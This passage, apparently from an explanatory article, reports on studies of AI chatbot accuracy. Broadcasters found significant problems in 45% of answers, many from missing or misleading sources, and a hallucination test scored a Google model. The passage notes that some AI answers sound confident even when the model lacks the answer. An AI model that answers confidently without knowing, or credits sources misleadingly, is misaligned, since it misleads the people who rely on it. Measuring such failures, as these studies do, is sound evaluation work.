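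The broadcasters' study had the harshest result. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from four chatbots and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Gemini's rate was 76%, far worse than the others, mainly because of missing or misleading sources, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of its answers were false. Broadcasters have an interest in how chatbots credit their work, and Google has released several Gemini models since the answers were generated in mid-2025.

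Artificial Analysis's test addresses an early complaint in Alba's stories, that Google's AI sounds confident even when it lacks the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. Carbon's overall score, its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, was 54. Together with its 11% hallucination rate, that implies Carbon got roughly 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, and mostly declined to answer the rest.

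This is a large improvement for the field. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced an earlier version of the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. But the test measures what a model can recall, while an AI Overview also depends on the pages that Google finds. A model that readily declines to answer when it can't recall a fact could still repeat a Reddit joke if one of those pages contained it.
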